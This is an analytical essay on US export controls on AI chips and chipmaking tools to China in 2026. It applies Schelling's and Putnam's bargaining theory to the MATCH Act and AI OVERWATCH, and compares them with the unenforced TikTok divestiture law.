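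The argument is stronger for chipmaking tools, because Chinese factories want ASML's machines and Beijing has not discouraged them from buying. Trump can now promise Xi not to press the Dutch for tighter limits, but the MATCH Act would make that promise hard to keep. According to Amuse on X, the Senate text gives officials 150 days to act, plus one waiver of up to 90 days. If Trump signed the bill in late December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or in late August with the full waiver. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips.

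The newsletter's main concern is bargaining with allies. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump in Miami. If Jetten offered to stop servicing the best Dutch scanners at several Chinese plants immediately, in return for case-by-case licensing of sales to older factories, Trump might prefer that to a wider restriction that took longer to work. The MATCH Act would let Trump accept the offer only if the Dutch rules had the same effect as the American ones.

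Presidents have sometimes used this kind of freedom well. In Trump's first term, the United States could not block the sale of one of ASML's most advanced machines to China, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch government, which let the export license lapse. But the newsletter also cites a House investigation that found a large gap in the controls. Five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, even though the executive branch already had the power to press allies.

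### Tied hands as an advantage

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who understands this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

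Schelling applied the same reasoning to the U.S. government. If the executive branch can make any deal it likes, foreign governments may expect it to give in rather than let the talks fail. If a law limits what it can accept, and Congress clearly will not change the law in time, the other side can see that the executive branch's position is firm.

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described such negotiations as "two-level games", in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. He called the set of agreements that could win approval at home the leader's "win-set". A small win-set can bring better terms, because the leader can say he would like to agree but could never get the deal accepted at home. If it is too small, no deal satisfies both countries and the talks fail.

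The chip bills can illustrate this with a hypothetical example. Suppose Beijing would trade rare-earth licenses for the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, but is holding out for Blackwell, at about 36,000, and Trump would allow Blackwell sales if he had to. The two sides could then agree on any limit between those chips. AI OVERWATCH's limit of 21,000 would rule out most of that range, and Beijing would have to settle for something close to the H200. The SAFE Chips Act, which set its limit at the level of the H20, would have left no deal that both sides could accept.

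Trump does not appear to have argued to Beijing that Congress limits what he can offer. The published readouts of the 2026 summits do not show him citing Congress as a reason to refuse anything. In Shenzhen he told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were "in charge of things", according to NDTV. He also described future Blackwell sales as his own decision. Both statements make it harder to convince Beijing that Congress constrains him.

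The argument also covers only part of what the two countries negotiate. Schelling was writing about contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and he set aside deals that benefit both. A ban would help Trump refuse China Blackwell chips, but it would not help him get rare earths, because he needs something to offer for them. Putnam warned that when each domestic group fixes the national position on the issue it cares about most, the package is almost sure to be unacceptable abroad.

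A binding commitment can also shift the bargaining to other parties. In Schelling's example, the seller can go to the third party and offer it a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Amuse on X expects the Dutch to lobby Congress, seek support in Brussels and wait to see whether anyone enforces the law. When the chip provisions entered the Senate defense bill in July, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington acknowledged that the bill was a domestic matter but rejected "inserting negative content about China" into it, Chow reported. Beijing would find it much harder to strike a deal with Congress than with Trump.

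### The TikTok law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it did not sell, American companies could not distribute or host the app after that date. The House passed the law 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously two days before the deadline. The penalty was $5,000 per user, and TikTok had 170 million American users, so a company that broke the law could in theory have owed $850 billion.

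The law worked for about 12 hours, according to *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025). Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores. Oracle and Akamai shut off the servers, then restored service that evening, apparently after informal assurances from Trump's campaign. On January 20, Trump took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one 90-day extension, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump did not certify this and kept postponing enforcement.

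Attorney General Pam Bondi and her acting predecessor sent letters to ten companies, including Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In many of them the Justice Department said it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for the period when the TikTok ban went unenforced. Bondi also argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the law should not be read to restrict his powers in those areas. Rozenshtein (2025) replies in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce, and doubts that the promises would bind a later administration. Executive Functions' *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* calls the refusals "blatantly unlawful".

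The TikTok negotiations produced a sale. The White House and the Chinese government agreed on terms in principle in September 2025, Axios reported. Trump then extended the deadline again, to January 23, 2026, and the parties closed the deal by January 22, according to Caixin Global (2026). The new joint venture, controlled by investors including Oracle, licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The deal may not comply with the law, which forbids "any cooperation" with ByteDance on operating the algorithm, according to Fortune (2026).

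In June 2025 Rozenshtein thought Beijing had little reason to approve a sale of TikTok if it believed Trump would never enforce the ban. Beijing agreed three months later, but to terms that kept ByteDance's algorithm in the business. The law probably helped Trump, since his 2020 order to sell TikTok had not produced a sale. But because he did not enforce the law, he could accept less than Congress had demanded.

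### Which chip limits a president could ignore

The TikTok law banned something companies were already doing, so the app stayed online if the government did nothing. But Nvidia cannot legally ship a Blackwell chip to China without a license, so the chip stays out if BIS does nothing. To get around AI OVERWATCH's ban, BIS would have to issue a license the law forbids, or the attorney general would have to promise not to prosecute unlicensed exports.

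Such a promise is conceivable, because large companies relied on one in the TikTok case. But Nvidia would be betting that the next administration would honor it, and Democrats in Congress would be investigating from the start. The sales would be hard to stop in court because, as Rozenshtein notes, private plaintiffs generally cannot demand that the government prosecute someone else.

The MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act are easier to ignore, because both need the Commerce Department to write new rules, and exports would continue as before if it did not. The Senate text of the MATCH Act may even allow the department not to write them. According to Amuse on X, Commerce must act once officials certify that an ally has not aligned its rules, that diplomacy has failed and that delay is causing harm. An administration could avoid acting by declining to certify. The newsletter also reports that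 the Dutch trade minister has said his government would ask Washington not to enforce the law.

The claim that enforcement decides everything is too strong for Blackwell chips but plausible for chipmaking tools, where Beijing probably has more to lose. Even for tools, an unenforced law could strengthen Trump's bargaining position, because the Dutch and the Chinese would know that he or his successor could start enforcing it at any time.

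### How Beijing reads Washington

China responded to the November rule on rented computing power mainly with a threat. On November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule, the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. It argued that the rule departed from the consensus the two leaders had reached, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had not named a countermeasure by the time Xi received Trump in Shenzhen on November 18.

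Chinese commentators blamed American domestic politics more than Trump. Chen Hong of East China Normal University thought political pressure and "departmental power struggles" had led the Commerce Department to issue its AI chip rule hastily, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) that the Republicans' midterm losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Scholars quoted in the state press rarely contradict the government, so these comments are better evidence of Beijing's preferred message than of its private analysis.

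Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the controversy over Jensen Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. She advised Beijing to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team and not to reimpose its rare-earth controls, because that would destroy the truce.

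Beijing can blame officials and legislators for a control, which lets it object while still treating Trump as a friend. Blaming them also gives Trump some of the advantage Schelling described, though he has not claimed it. If Chinese leaders think his rivals are responsible for new controls, they have reason to keep him satisfied and less reason to expect him to remove those controls.

But Chinese leaders also have reason to doubt Trump's promises. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader breaks an agreement because he cannot get it approved at home, and he thought the separation of powers made other countries warier of dealing with the United States. Trump's own administration issued the November rule, so Congress had not forced it on him. Chinese leaders may find it hard to tell whether Trump chose to tighten the controls or his officials pushed him into it.

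### The prospects for AI safety talks

Guo Shan's view that the Nvidia scandal has made AI safety talks less likely rests on the same confusion about who speaks for Washington. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen is evidence against that view. Two days after the commerce ministry's threat, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety, and the readout did not make this conditional on chip controls. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI safety regulation and would work on it together, CNA reported.

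The readout shows that Beijing had not withdrawn its offer to talk, but not that the talks are making progress, since such statements are easy to make and the planned incident channel still has no published scope. An announced date, with named officials on both sides, would be much stronger evidence against Guo's view.

### Whether deals taught Beijing to buy back controls

In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, Senator Chuck Schumer said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that Democrats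 had stood by while technology left the country under Biden.

Critics also argue that if Beijing learns it can get a control removed by withholding rare earths, it has a reason to keep them scarce and to answer each new control with another shortage. Negotiations then become repeated trades of controls for rare earths, and officials have less chance to build routine ways of settling disputes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a related point without blaming Trump's deals. He told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents need not intervene in every dispute.

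The events of 2025 fit this account. Washington lifted the curbs on chip-design software after a dispute over rare earths, and it suspended the affiliates rule about a month after announcing it. The commerce ministry's complaint in November 2026 also fits. It treated a new control as a breach of the leaders' understanding, although no published term of the truce forbids new controls.

There is also evidence against the critics' case. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, so it was using minerals this way before Trump returned. Trump's deals have not included the performance thresholds from 2022 and 2023, apart from his separate decision on the H200. And BIS put the November rule into force on the day Trump met Xi, despite Beijing's threat. The critics would have a much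 stronger case if the administration softened that rule in exchange for a longer truce.

A ban on Blackwell sales would show Beijing that one control was not negotiable, at least for 18 months. AI OVERWATCH's clauses on remote access could do the same for some limits on rented computing power. But the affiliates rule would still depend on BIS, so Beijing could keep pressing for concessions on it.

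### What analysts expect in 2027

Analysts have made several forecasts, mostly to CNA or Bloomberg, for the period after the new Congress takes office. The table lists each one alongside what had happened by the Shenzhen summit.

| Forecast | Who made it | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions like the MATCH Act's would cross a "red line", and China would be willing to retaliate | Chim Lee, Economist Intelligence Unit | China answered the affiliates rule with rare-earth controls in ten days, but answered the November 2026 rule only with a threat |
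| Relations will become "tit-for-tat", with China restricting rare earths again | William Yang, International Crisis Group | The truce was in force, though rare-earth shipments were still low |
| Trump will have less room to deliver what he has promised | Guo Shan, Hutong Research | The tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods had no start date, but they were already slow before the midterms |
| The fallout from the Huang affair could still cause a major escalation | Zhu Feng, Nanjing University | Washington tightened its rules on rented chips, and the leaders met as planned |

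Yang's forecast will face an early test, because the truce expires on January 10, a week after the new Congress takes office.
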